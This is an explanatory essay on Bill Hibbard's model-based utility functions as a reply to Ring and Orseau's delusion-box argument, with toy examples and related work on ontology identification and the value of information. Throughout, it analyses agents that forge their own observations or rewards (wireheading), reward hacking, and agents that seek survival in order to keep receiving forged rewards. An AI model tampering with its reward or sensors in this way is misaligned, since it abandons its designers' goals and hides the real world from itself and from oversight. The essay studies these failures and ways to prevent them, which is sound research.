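# Bill Hibbard's Model-Based Utility Functions and the Problem of Self-Deluding Agents

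## Why a learning agent would falsify its own observations

In the theory of artificial intelligence, self-delusion is when an agent falsifies its own observations because the false ones earn it a higher score. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that most idealised learning agents would do this if they could, and would then disregard the world they were built to act on. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard replied that such an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then compute its score from the states of that model.

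### The agent and its environment

Both papers use a mathematical framework that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the 2000s. At each time step, the agent sends an action to the environment and gets back an observation. The history, written h, is the record of all actions and observations so far, in order.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a huge collection of candidates, each a computer program that takes in actions and outputs observations. It gives each program q a prior weight ρ(q), which expresses how plausible q is before any evidence arrives. A program remains a candidate only as long as it reproduces the history, meaning that it would have answered the agent's actions with exactly the observations the agent received. The probability of a history, ρ(h), is the total prior weight of the programs that fit it. To predict what will follow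 an action, the agent adds up, for each possible observation, the weights of the remaining programs that would output it next.

A utility function u gives every history a number from 0 to 1. A discount function w says how much a given step in the future counts, and it shrinks fast enough (or drops to zero at some horizon) that the total stays finite. Two rules then fix the value v of any possible future:

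v(h) = w(|h| − t) · u(h) + the largest v(ha) over all actions a

v(ha) = the sum, over all observations o, of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here t is the time at which the agent is deciding, |h| is the length of the imagined history, and ha is that history followed by the action a. The first rule scores the history so far, on the assumption that the agent will choose the best actions from there. The second averages over the possible observations, because the environment supplies them. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compares this alternation between choosing the best action and averaging to minimax, the look-ahead method of game-playing programs. The agent calculates these values and takes the action with the highest one.

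AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is this scheme with a particular prior and a particular utility. The prior weight of a program q is 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits, so if two programs both fit the history and one is three bits longer, the shorter one gets eight times the weight. The utility is a reward. Each observation includes a number between 0 and 1, and u(h) is the latest such number. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) describes the main idea as replacing the true probabilities, which the agent cannot know, with this universal prior. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other way of choosing has a higher expected reward under that prior. No computer can run it exactly. It is only "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce better and better approximations to its choices but can never determine that it has finished. The theory is still used as a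 reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

Ring, Orseau and Hibbard all treat the reward as one choice of the utility function u among many. This generalization needs care because some of the candidate programs stop producing output partway, and one must decide what utility to give the incomplete histories. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work through this problem in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They judge that Orseau's general setting only hinted at a wide class of utility functions without developing it rigorously. This problem is separate from self-delusion, and the delusion argument relies on simple comparisons of value.

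### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau assume that a real-world agent with a lot of control over its surroundings will also have control over its own inputs. They model this with an imaginary device, the delusion box, that sits between the agent and the rest of the world.

Each action combines an ordinary action, which goes to the "inner" environment (the world proper), with a small program d, which goes to the box. The inner environment returns an observation, the box runs d on it, and the agent receives the output. At the start d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent may send any program. Suppose the world returns a camera image of an untidy room and a reward of 0.2. The agent can have d keep the image and change the reward to 1, or discard both and substitute a picture of a tidy room. The inner environment has no access to d, so it does not react to the forgery.

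Ring and Orseau put four kinds of agent in front of this box. They differ only in their utility and discount functions.

A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI counts the rewards it observes over a fixed number of future steps. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 every time. Whether it does so depends on the probability p it assigns to the box existing. The mean reward it expects if it leaves the box alone is m.

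If it tries the box, it gets 1 per step in the case where the box is real and at worst 0 in the case where it isn't. So trying is worth at least p. If it abstains, it gets m in the case where the box is real. For the other case Ring and Orseau are generous and allow it the maximum, 1. So abstaining is worth at most pm + (1 − p). The box is certain to win once

p > pm + 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − m).

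An agent that averages 0.5 by honest means will therefore use the box by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists. An agent that averages 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. The threshold reaches 100% only when m = 1, and an agent with that average has nothing to gain from cheating.

The threshold is an upper limit (Ring and Orseau write "no later than"), and probably a loose one, since agents usually don't get perfect rewards in worlds without delusion boxes. If the agent loses nothing by trying a box that turns out not to exist, any probability above zero is enough. But the argument does require the agent to explore, because it isn't told that its actions have two parts and can't find the box without trying out the second part. Ring and Orseau assume that it has experimented until p is as high as necessary, and Hibbard makes the same assumption when he restates the argument.

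The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, at most once, and the value of reaching it halves with each step of delay. It recognises the goal by its observations, so if some short string of observations would count as success, the agent can have the box print that string. If the forgery takes 3 steps and the honest route takes 10, then by Ring and Orseau's formula the agent will choose the forgery when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2^(3−10), or 1/128, which is less than 1%. If the honest route is as short as the forged one, the agent gains nothing by forging.

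The prediction-seeking agent gets a 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining candidate environments by weight, so the agent makes roughly as many errors in learning an environment as the environment has bits of complexity. Learning a complicated world in full might take a thousand errors, but learning only that it contains a delusion box takes far fewer. Once the agent puts more than half of its belief on worlds with a box, it has the box print something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros, and predicts that perfectly from then on.

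The knowledge-seeking agent is nearly the opposite. Its utility is −ρ(h), evaluated at one distant step, so it does best when very few candidate programs could have produced its final history. (This utility runs from −1 to 0, outside the official range, but adding 1 would not change the agent's choices.) The box doesn't help this agent, because every world containing the box would deliver the agent's scripted observations equally well, so they cannot rule out any of those worlds. The agent leaves the box alone to get uncorrupted observations, which can rule some of them out. Ring and Orseau argue only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box, and only for a variant that already knows the true environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

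The first three agents go wrong to different degrees. The reward-seeker overwrites only its reward, a single number, and can leave its other observations intact, so it still sees the world. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who keeps the full use of his reason. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world. A deluded agent that can see may still be harmful. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reward-seeker then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it must survive to keep receiving the forged rewards.

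Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard agrees that the proofs are incomplete, but he accepts the conclusion and points out that it is general. The reasoning does not depend on how the agent arrives at its probabilities, so it applies to much more than AIXI. A better learner would not avoid the problem, because it would find the box sooner. The agent isn't making a mistake, since the forged history is the best one available by the only measure it has.

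### Wireheading

The older name for this kind of failure is wireheading, which comes from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats will work to receive an electric current in certain parts of the brain. The discovery came by accident when James Olds aimed an electrode at a region that controls sleep, missed, and saw the rat keep returning to the corner of the box where it had last received a shock.

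Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's own description of what came next. The experimenters deprived a rat of food for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to run to that point and always stopped there without going on to the food. Another rat had a lever that switched on the current, and it pressed the lever about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the power, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

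*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a more extreme later case, in which an animal stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain, however, slowed down considerably when they had the lever all day. In other studies, rats chose the current over food even when they starved as a result. This doesn't show that the current itself destroys the appetite. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that rats stimulated continuously for up to six weeks lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight. The starving rats had to choose between the current and food, and that choice is what makes them comparable to an agent with a delusion box.

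Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, spells out an exact parallel between wireheading and the reward-seeking agent's use of the delusion box. The rat presses a bar to send current to the reward centre of its brain, and the agent sends the box a program that raises its observed reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have no reward signal to stimulate. Hibbard thinks the box is still the natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to them, but he presents this as something a reader has to accept, and his claim that his own agents avoid wireheading depends on it.

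Wireheading is one kind of reward hacking. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models? (2025)* defines it as an agent interfering with how rewards are computed or observed, whereas reward hacking also includes cases in which the measurement works as designed but the design was poor. Ring and Orseau give an example of poor design in which the sensors stay accurate. A robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore, soon discovers that driving in circles is optimal.

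Daniel Dewey raised a related problem at the same 2011 conference in *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011). He observed that an agent built by reinforcement learning has the goal of maximising expected reward. People don't have this goal, so very capable agents of this type will often work at cross-purposes to us. Hibbard reads him as saying that they will rearrange their environment to get the rewards whether or not they accomplish what their designers intended. An agent could do this without a delusion box, even if it observed everything accurately. Dewey's remedy was the "value learner", which assigns probabilities to a pool of possible utility functions and updates them on whatever its designers have told it to count as evidence.

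Ring and Orseau suggested that the knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it was the only one of the four agents to behave as designed. It avoids the delusion box because of a highly specialised utility function and a discount function that counts only a single future moment, and neither lets a designer specify goals such as a patient's recovery or a clean river. Hibbard instead wanted an approach that would work for the many different agents people might want to build, so he left the choice of goal open and changed what the agent computes its utility from.

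## How utility is computed from a learned model

Hibbard took the idea from how he thinks about his dogs. While he was writing the paper they were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them he believed that they were resting. He cares about their happiness, and he judged that they were reasonably happy from his mental model of the house, built from earlier observations. Someone who cares about dogs in this way will avoid anything that would give him a false idea of how they are. He can still watch films, because he knows they are make-believe and keeps what he sees in them separate from his model of the real world.

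In Hibbard's proposal, an agent infers a program that explains its history, finds in that program the things its designer specified, and computes utility from the state of those things.

### Choosing the program

Hibbard replaces AIXI's weighted collection of programs with a single program that can make random choices. He thinks the universe is random and that one such program describes it more simply than a distribution over many deterministic programs. The change also lets the utility function be computed from a single set of internal variables.

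Hibbard considers two kinds of program. A Markov decision process has a finite list of states and a table of probabilities for the next state and observation after each action. A dynamic Bayesian network splits the state into several variables, each with its own rule for how it depends on the others. In both, some of the state can be hidden, so the agent has to infer it.

The agent wants the program q that is most probable given its history h. By Bayes's theorem, P(q | h) = P(h | q) · ρ(q) / P(h). Since P(h) is the same for every program, the agent can ignore it and choose

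λ(h) = the program q with the largest P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations the agent received, given the agent's actions. ρ(q) is again 2^(−|q|), so a model one bit longer must make the history at least twice as probable to score as well as the shorter one.

Hibbard's 2014 book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which reworks the whole proposal, calculates P(h | q) for a program with two hidden states, s0 and s1. The program starts in s0, and over three steps the agent observes 1, then 0, then 1. Only two sequences of hidden states could have produced these observations. One moves to s1 on the first step and has probability 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2. The other stays in s0 on the first step and has probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024. P(h | q) is the sum of these two probabilities, 0.224.

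### Matching and scoring

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the function can't refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard instead has the designer write a specification, a description that the agent later matches to some structure in the model. The specification may consist of text, images, sounds, tables of numbers or mathematics. For the utility function "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the designer might supply a name, an address and some recordings, and the agent would have to find the parts of its model that represent Smith and his health. If the agent finds no match, it either fails or keeps learning in case it finds one later. The match may also change as the model improves.

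How much of this is necessary depends on what the designer knows. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, they can program the model in advance and write the utility function directly in its terms. If they know nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible, but Hibbard argues that other utility functions do no better. The designer of a goal-seeking agent would have to know which observations indicate success. The designer of a reward-seeking agent assumes that rewards from the environment accurately indicate what the agent should do, which is already significant knowledge. Hibbard places the physical world between these two cases, and he needs specifications for this middle case.

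Once the agent has a match, it can compute utility. It usually can't tell exactly what the hidden states have been, so it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = the sum, over all internal histories z, of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

An internal history z is one complete sequence of the program's hidden states, and u_q(h, z) is the utility if that sequence occurred. Suppose that s1 in the two-state program represents contented dogs, and that the designer wants the dogs to have been content after the first step. The sequence through s1 has a utility of 1 and a probability of 0.2/0.224, or about 0.89. The other sequence has a utility of 0, so u(h) is about 0.89. After the first observation alone, u(h) would have been 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The second observation was much more likely to follow s1 than s0, so it raised the agent's estimate of the probability that the dogs had been content after the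 first step.

### Why the agent's own actions count

Ring and Orseau defined the utilities of their reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents from observations alone. Hibbard's utility function also depends on actions, and the construction would fail without them. Suppose the agent forges a picture of two contented dogs that is identical to a real photograph. A utility computed only from observations would be the same in both cases. Hibbard's function can give the two cases different utilities because the history also contains the action that ordered the forgery, and the agent has learned by experiment that after such an action it observes whatever it asked for.

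In the book's formula, the probability of an internal history, P(z | h, q), is proportional to the probability of z given the agent's actions times the probability of the observations given both z and the actions. If the camera is accurate, a happy picture is much more likely when the dogs are content than when they are miserable, so seeing one raises the probability that they are content. If the agent forges the picture, the second probability is the same whether the dogs are content or miserable, so it cancels out. An agent that put the chance of contented dogs at 70% before the forgery still puts it at 70% afterwards, so it gains nothing. Whether it also loses something depends on what its utility function rewards, which Hibbard addresses with two small worked examples.

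### Training and computability

A new agent does not yet have a model good enough to compute utility from. Hibbard therefore gives it a temporary training utility function, which makes it explore and learn until time step M, when the mature, model-based function replaces it. A designer may be able to choose M from experience with similar agents, or the agent can set M itself by checking how well its model predicts. In many real settings learning should continue after M, so he lets the agent mix the two functions or alternate between them.

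The 2012 paper leaves the training function open. The book suggests −ρ(h), the utility of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. One advantage is that this agent has little use for a delusion box, but during training it still acts in the world without regard for what its designer cares about. Hibbard addresses this in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a conference paper from later in 2012, by dividing the work. One program only infers a model and reports it. Meanwhile, many separate agents of human-level ability, which he assumes to be safe, act in the world and talk to people. A second-stage agent then uses the finished model.

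Hibbard also wanted a utility function that a computer could evaluate in finite time, and his Proposition 1 states that this function meets that requirement. The proof is that both of his model types have finitely many states, so there are finitely many internal histories to add up. However, the proposition assumes that the agent has already found its program, possibly by an approximate method, and that the matching algorithm always halts. An algorithm that always halted and reported "no match" would satisfy the second assumption, so the proposition is no evidence that the agent will find the right match, or any match.

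In the journal paper, Hibbard wrote that he knew of no algorithm for finding the best program, and he suggested searching only programs up to a certain length. The conference paper solved this problem in theory by limiting how long the best program can be. A program that prints the observations from a stored table reproduces the history with probability 1, so if it is n bits long, it scores 2^(−n). (The conference paper uses a slightly different prior, but the book gives the argument in this form.) Any longer program has a smaller prior and reproduces the history with probability at most 1, so it must score less. The best program is therefore no longer than n bits, and the agent can try every program up to that length.

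For a table of 1,000 bits, the search for the best program could involve 2^1000 programs. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the history, and Hibbard acknowledges that the procedure is not practical. A real agent would have to use an existing approximate learning method and accept a good program instead of the best one, so its utility function would also be an approximation.

### Which model scores an imagined future

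To plan, the agent has to compute the utility of histories that haven't happened yet. The journal paper uses h both for the history from which the agent infers its model and for the history it scores. Read literally, this allows the agent to infer a new model for every imagined future, using the observations it would have made by then. That would create a loophole, because the agent could choose its actions for the sake of the model they would lead it to infer. Hibbard doesn't discuss this reading, and in his examples the agent scores every history with one model that it has already learned.

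Suppose the specification for the dogs is a set of old photographs. The agent might fill the house with toy dogs that resemble the photographs more closely than the ageing animals do, expecting that the toys, which never go hungry, will be the best match in its next model. This fails if the agent computes utility with its present model, because the specification already picks out the living dogs in that model, and buying toys does nothing for them.

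The notation of the conference paper rules the loophole out. There h0 is the actual history up to the present, q0 = λ(h0) is the model inferred from it, and h′ is any future that extends h0. The agent scores every such future with the same q0:

u(h′) = the sum, over all internal histories z′ consistent with h′, of P(z′ | h′, q0) · u0(h′, z′)

The book uses a "two-argument utility function", which takes two histories as separate arguments. The model is learned from the first, and the function scores the second.

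The agent must learn a new model periodically, perhaps at every time step, and Hibbard writes these updates into the agent's definition. The utility function changes along with the model, so Hibbard concedes in the book that an agent might see an advantage, by its current utility function, in removing the updates.

### Whether the model contains what the designer meant

This requires the agent to find the parts of the program that represent the dogs. Hibbard gives no algorithm for doing so. He assumes that the utility function includes one, and he points to research on recognising people and objects from descriptions. But recognising John Smith in a photograph is a different task from finding the lines of a program that represent him, especially when an automatic search has selected the program for brevity and fit rather than readability.

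Self-delusion could return if the specification matches the wrong variable in the model. A model of a house with a camera may have one variable for the dogs and another for the camera's picture of the dogs. If the specification matches the picture, the agent has a reason to forge the picture. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) distinguish the "inner state" of the world from the condition of the agent's sensors. They warn that if the agent represents states opaquely, it may be hard or impossible to identify all the states in which it is not deluded. They think identifying a few such states is much more feasible, for example by running the agent in situations where its designers are sure it is not deluded.

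The learned model may also contain nothing that matches what the utility function refers to. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes how this can happen when an agent replaces its ontology, the set of things and states that make up its model. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designer has defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to a quantum model, which may not include atoms at all, its goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc also notes that a programmer can assign utilities by hand only in an ontology the programmer understands, and that the programmer may not understand an ontology the agent has learned from experience.

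De Blanc proposed a partial remedy for models much like Hibbard's Markov decision processes. Two tables translate between the old model and the new one, each giving, for every state of one model, probabilities over the states of the other. A search adjusts both tables until each model predicts the other's behaviour as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, and which discovers that the corridor has five cells rather than four. In the best of ten runs, the tables matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells, so the translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. It also requires an old model in which someone has already assigned the utilities,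 while Hibbard's designer starts with only a description.

The LessWrong article *ontology identification* works through a harder case, an agent that is supposed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, meaning carbon in which each atom is bound to four other carbon atoms. AIXI's candidate programs can be any code. Their outputs have a known meaning because they have to match the data from the agent's camera, but there is no general rule for finding carbon atoms in the rest of the code. One suggestion in the article is to allow only dynamic Bayesian networks, which are one of Hibbard's two model types. Because these are causal models, a designer can at least ask for the cause of a picture of a diamond. This might still fail if the network's only natural way to represent the world is to simulate another program that simulates the world.

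To illustrate the danger of restricting the models, the article describes an agent that can only believe in worlds made of classical atoms. The agent's simplest explanation for the results of quantum experiments would be an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer. The match can also break without new physics, because an agent is likely to discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revises its theory of matter.

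*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a match between two agents that make identical predictions but may use different hidden variables. One agent's concept can always be computed from the other's hidden variables if it meets two conditions with respect to two separate parts of the world. Either part alone must be enough to work out the concept's value, and once that value is known, neither part can give any further information about the other. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions, because any portion of the gas reveals the temperature and distant portions have nothing else in common. Any model that accounts for everything the portions have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form.

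Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other concept has this guarantee. The second agent might use either of the two parts as its hidden variable, so the first agent's concept has to be computable from each part alone. Approximate versions of the conditions give approximate guarantees, but some pairs of observations have no such concept at all. It is far from clear that a dog's contentment or John Smith's health would qualify. Even where the guarantee holds, it establishes only that a translation exists, and someone still has to find it.

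Some evidence from practice is encouraging. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts, and that different neural networks seem to converge on similar internal representations. But the theory is at an early stage. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, Levine (2026) asks whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that ours cannot express, and calls natural latents "a first answer".

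Hibbard concedes that a specification may match nothing or several things, and that his approach won't work in arbitrary environments. He expects it to work in the physical world, because people who can build agents this complex will probably know enough about the environment to make valid assumptions and write flexible specifications. Designers do know that dogs exist and what they are like, but the program that best predicts the agent's observations may still have no part that corresponds to a dog.

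In his 2013 note on wireheading, Hibbard also replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. His example is that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. This reply works for models that make wrong predictions, since their errors tend to show. But a model can predict perfectly and still divide up the world differently from its designer. The book describes how this could happen. If some shorter program gives every history the same probability as the true program, the agent will never select the true one, however long it observes. Both programs would make the same predictions about the pistol, so no accident would reveal that the agent had the wrong one.

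## The two examples in which the agent forgoes the delusion box

An agent that computes utility from its model gains nothing by forging a picture of happy dogs, but that alone doesn't give it a reason to avoid forging one. Hibbard looks for a reason in two toy worlds small enough to describe completely. In both worlds, every variable is true or false, the agent's actions don't affect the world, and the agent has a switch that replaces what it sees with values it chooses.

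### A hidden variable in a seven-step cycle

The first world has three variables, s, r and v. They change at each step by these rules:

s = (previous r) xor (previous v), flipped with probability 0.01

r = previous s

v = previous r

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent sees s and v but never r. It controls four action variables, a, b, c and d. Setting b to true turns on the delusion box, and the agent then sees c and d in place of s and v. The variable a only records a guess and affects nothing.

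After training, the agent gets a utility of 1 when a equals r and 0 otherwise. The specification for r is "the environment variable that is not observed".

As long as no flip occurs, the world goes round a cycle of seven states (1 means true):

| Step | s (seen) | r (hidden) | v (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
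| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After step 7 the cycle starts again. The one remaining combination, with all three variables false, repeats until a flip of s puts the world back into the cycle.

The agent can tell that it isn't observing everything. It sees s and v both true at steps 3 and 5, but v turns false after step 3 and s turns false after step 5. Two true-or-false variables also have only four combinations, so no fixed rule for two variables can produce a cycle of seven steps. If the agent uses the box to overwrite both of its observations for a few steps and then turns it off, the cycle has usually advanced by that number of steps. Variables that the agent can't overwrite must therefore store the position in the cycle, and it takes three of them to represent seven positions.

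Hibbard's Statement 2 is that, with enough training, the agent will very likely learn the rules above. He argues that they are the shortest rules that fit. Rules that only copy variables can't generate the cycle, so at least one rule must combine two variables. The simplest candidates have one such rule and two that only copy. He wrote a short program to try all 1,458 cases, given 3 ways to combine two variables ("and", "or" and "xor"), 3 variables that could receive the result, 9 choices of inputs, 9 choices of what the other two variables copy, and 2 starting values for the hidden variable. Two cases reproduced the cycle, and they are the same rule with r and v in a different order.

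The search covers only the cycle without flips. The agent also has to learn how often flips occur, and the preference for short programs helps because 99/100 takes fewer symbols to write than other numbers very close to it. Coincidences are harder to exclude. If the flips happened to fall mostly on steps when the agent had set a to true, the agent might conclude that a causes them. Hibbard admits that infinitely many such coincidences are possible, so he says "very likely" and calls his reasoning an argument rather than a proof.

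The utility function must identify r in whatever model the agent learns, so it matters that only one short set of rules fits. A different model could have a hidden variable that is always the opposite of r, with the other rules adjusted to compensate. It would predict every observation as well as the true model, but the specification would pick out the reversed variable and reward the agent for every wrong guess. The agent rejects this model only because its extra negations make it longer. Brevity is enough to settle what the hidden variable means in a world this small, but nothing guarantees that it would be enough for a model that contains John Smith.

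### What the box costs

Proposition 3 states that an agent with this model and utility function will not turn on the box. The agent's expected utility at each step is the probability that its guess matches r. If r is equally likely to be true or false, its expected utility is 0.5 whatever it guesses. To do better, it needs evidence about r, which comes only from s and v, and the box hides both. With the box on, the agent could still reason from its earlier observations, but each step brings another chance of a flip that it won't notice. It therefore expects less utility with the box on and leaves it off.

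The proof says which option is better but not by how much. The rules of the world are enough to work that out. With the box off, the agent always knows r, because r is a copy of the previous s, which the agent has just seen. (Hibbard's later book puts the accuracy at 0.99, but that is how well the agent could predict s.) If the agent turns the box on and leaves it on, its chance of guessing r falls as follows:

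| Steps since turning on the box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct guess | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9802 | 0.9706 | 0.9612 |

The guess at step 1 is safe because it depends on the last s the agent saw. The guesses at steps 2 and 3 each depend on one possible flip. At step 4 there are two possible flips, and the guess is right if neither or both happened, which has probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. After that, every seven steps add four more possible flips, so the agent's accuracy falls slowly towards 0.5. At step 71 it would still guess right about 72% of the time.

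Using the box for a single step lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.01 in total, because the agent misses one value of s and its next guess has a 1% chance of being wrong. After that it can see s again. The loss is above zero as long as the next step has any weight, so Proposition 3 holds at every step and not just in the long run.

This depends on looking not reducing the agent's utility. If each look reduced it by more than 0.01, the agent would do better to skip some. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, study agents that lose some reward when they look. One part of each action affects the world, and another part, like the switch in Hibbard's worlds, affects only what the agent sees. In their example, an agent is 80% sure which of two states it will be in, and each state calls for a different action. Acting on its best guess earns it 0.8 on average. Looking first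 earns it 1 − c, where c is the reward lost by looking, so it should look only when c is at most 0.2.

### A coin toss every four steps

In the second world, the agent has to predict a variable that it can see. The variable s keeps its value for four steps, and then a fair coin toss decides its value for the next four. Two other variables count the steps. The agent sees s when the delusion box is off and whatever it chooses when the box is on. During training, it can learn that s is separate from its observation by overwriting the observation for a step or two, turning the box off, and seeing the old value return. Its utility is 1 when the guess it made at the previous step equals s.

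Hibbard calculates that the agent can predict s at three steps out of four and has an even chance at the fourth, which gives an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it gets 0.5. He concludes that this agent will not delude itself either.

The 0.875 figure assumes that the agent sees the current s before it guesses the next one. In the framework Hibbard sets out at the start of his paper, the agent acts first and observes afterwards. In that order, it would have to guess blindly at two steps out of four and would average 0.75, which is still better than 0.5.

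A more serious limitation is that Hibbard compares only an agent that never uses the box with one that always uses it. Suppose the agent observes the environment without the box once every four steps, right after the coin toss. It then knows s until the next toss, so it scores as much as an agent that never uses the box. At the other three steps it has no preference about the box and might show itself anything. The example therefore rules out permanent delusion but allows the agent to be deluded three quarters of the time. This does no harm in this world, because s is all the agent needs to know.

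The result also depends on how the agent interprets its specification, "the environment variable that is observed". Hibbard takes this to mean s. Suppose the agent instead took it to mean the observation, which is s when the box is off and whatever the agent chooses when the box is on. The agent could then guess anything, have the box display that guess at the next step, and get a utility of 1 every time. It would use the box constantly, even though its utility function still refers to a variable in its model.

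### When looking pays

Hibbard lists as a limitation that his paper gives examples but no proof for any broad class of agents. How far the examples generalise depends on the claim that the agent gains nothing by forging its observations and the separate claim that it gains something by looking at the real ones.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* contains a short general proof that forging gains nothing. If utility depends only on what Everitt and Hutter call the inner state of the world, then the condition of the sensors drops out of the formula for expected utility, so the agent has no reason to tamper with them. If utility depends slightly on the sensors, by at most some small amount ε, then tampering can gain the agent at most ε. (Hibbard told them privately that he considers his utility functions different in spirit from the ones in this proof. They think a similar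 argument covers both.)

The condition on the utility function is necessary. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that is computed from the state of the world but equals the reward as it appears after any tampering. An agent with this function sets its sensors to show the maximum reward. The coin-toss agent with the misread specification does much the same.

In their proof, though, the agent has no reason to look, because it acts only once and has no later decision that could benefit from what it sees.

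Hibbard argues that agents with model-based utility functions must keep observing the world because maximising the utility formula requires them to "sharpen the probabilities" in it, which means estimating the state of the world more accurately. This is true in his two examples because the utility functions there reward a correct guess. An agent that thinks r is true with probability 0.7 expects a utility of 0.7 from its best guess. Once it has seen evidence that settles whether r is true, it gets 1.

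Finding out whether John Smith is healthy doesn't raise the agent's expected utility if its utility function is 1 when he is healthy and 0 when he is ill. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to Smith being healthy, so its expected utility is 0.7. If it looks, there is a 70% chance that it will find him healthy, giving a utility of 1, and a 30% chance that it will find him ill, giving a utility of 0. Looking would make the agent certain, but the average is still 0.7 because looking doesn't affect Smith's health.

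Looking can help if the agent can act on what it sees. Suppose Smith has either illness A, with probability 0.7, or illness B, with probability 0.3. One drug cures only A and another cures only B. Without a test, the agent gives him the drug for A and expects a utility of 0.7. With a test, it can always choose the right drug and expects a utility of 1, so the test is worth 0.3. Suppose instead that one drug cures either illness 90% of the time and the other cures either illness 50% of the time. The test is as informative as before, but the agent will give the better drug whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing and the agent would lose nothing by forging the result.

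The statistician I. J. Good published the general rule in 1967. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it only if the information might change what the agent does. The proof is that an agent with the information can choose the best act for each possible result, and on average this can't be worse than using one act for all of them, as the agent must without the information. Skyrms found that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the theorem in two unpublished pages in the 1920s.

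The theorem assumes that the agent expects to learn properly from what it sees and then to choose the best act. It also assumes that looking doesn't change anything relevant. Skyrms illustrates this second assumption with a film in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to check that it is. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may be false even when these assumptions hold, and that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. They think looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. This dispute doesn't affect Smith's treatment, since the test is useful there because the choice of drug depends on it.

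Hibbard's two worlds are a special case that engineers know well as active feature acquisition, in which a system decides which measurements to take before it makes a prediction. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) notes that maximising reward goes together with reducing uncertainty in these problems, because the environment is passive. In general, when an agent can see only part of its environment, the two need not go together. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows how to use a causal diagram to determine which variables a decision-maker could benefit from knowing before it decides. If nothing the agent can do affects Smith's health, it could not benefit from knowing any variable, including his health.

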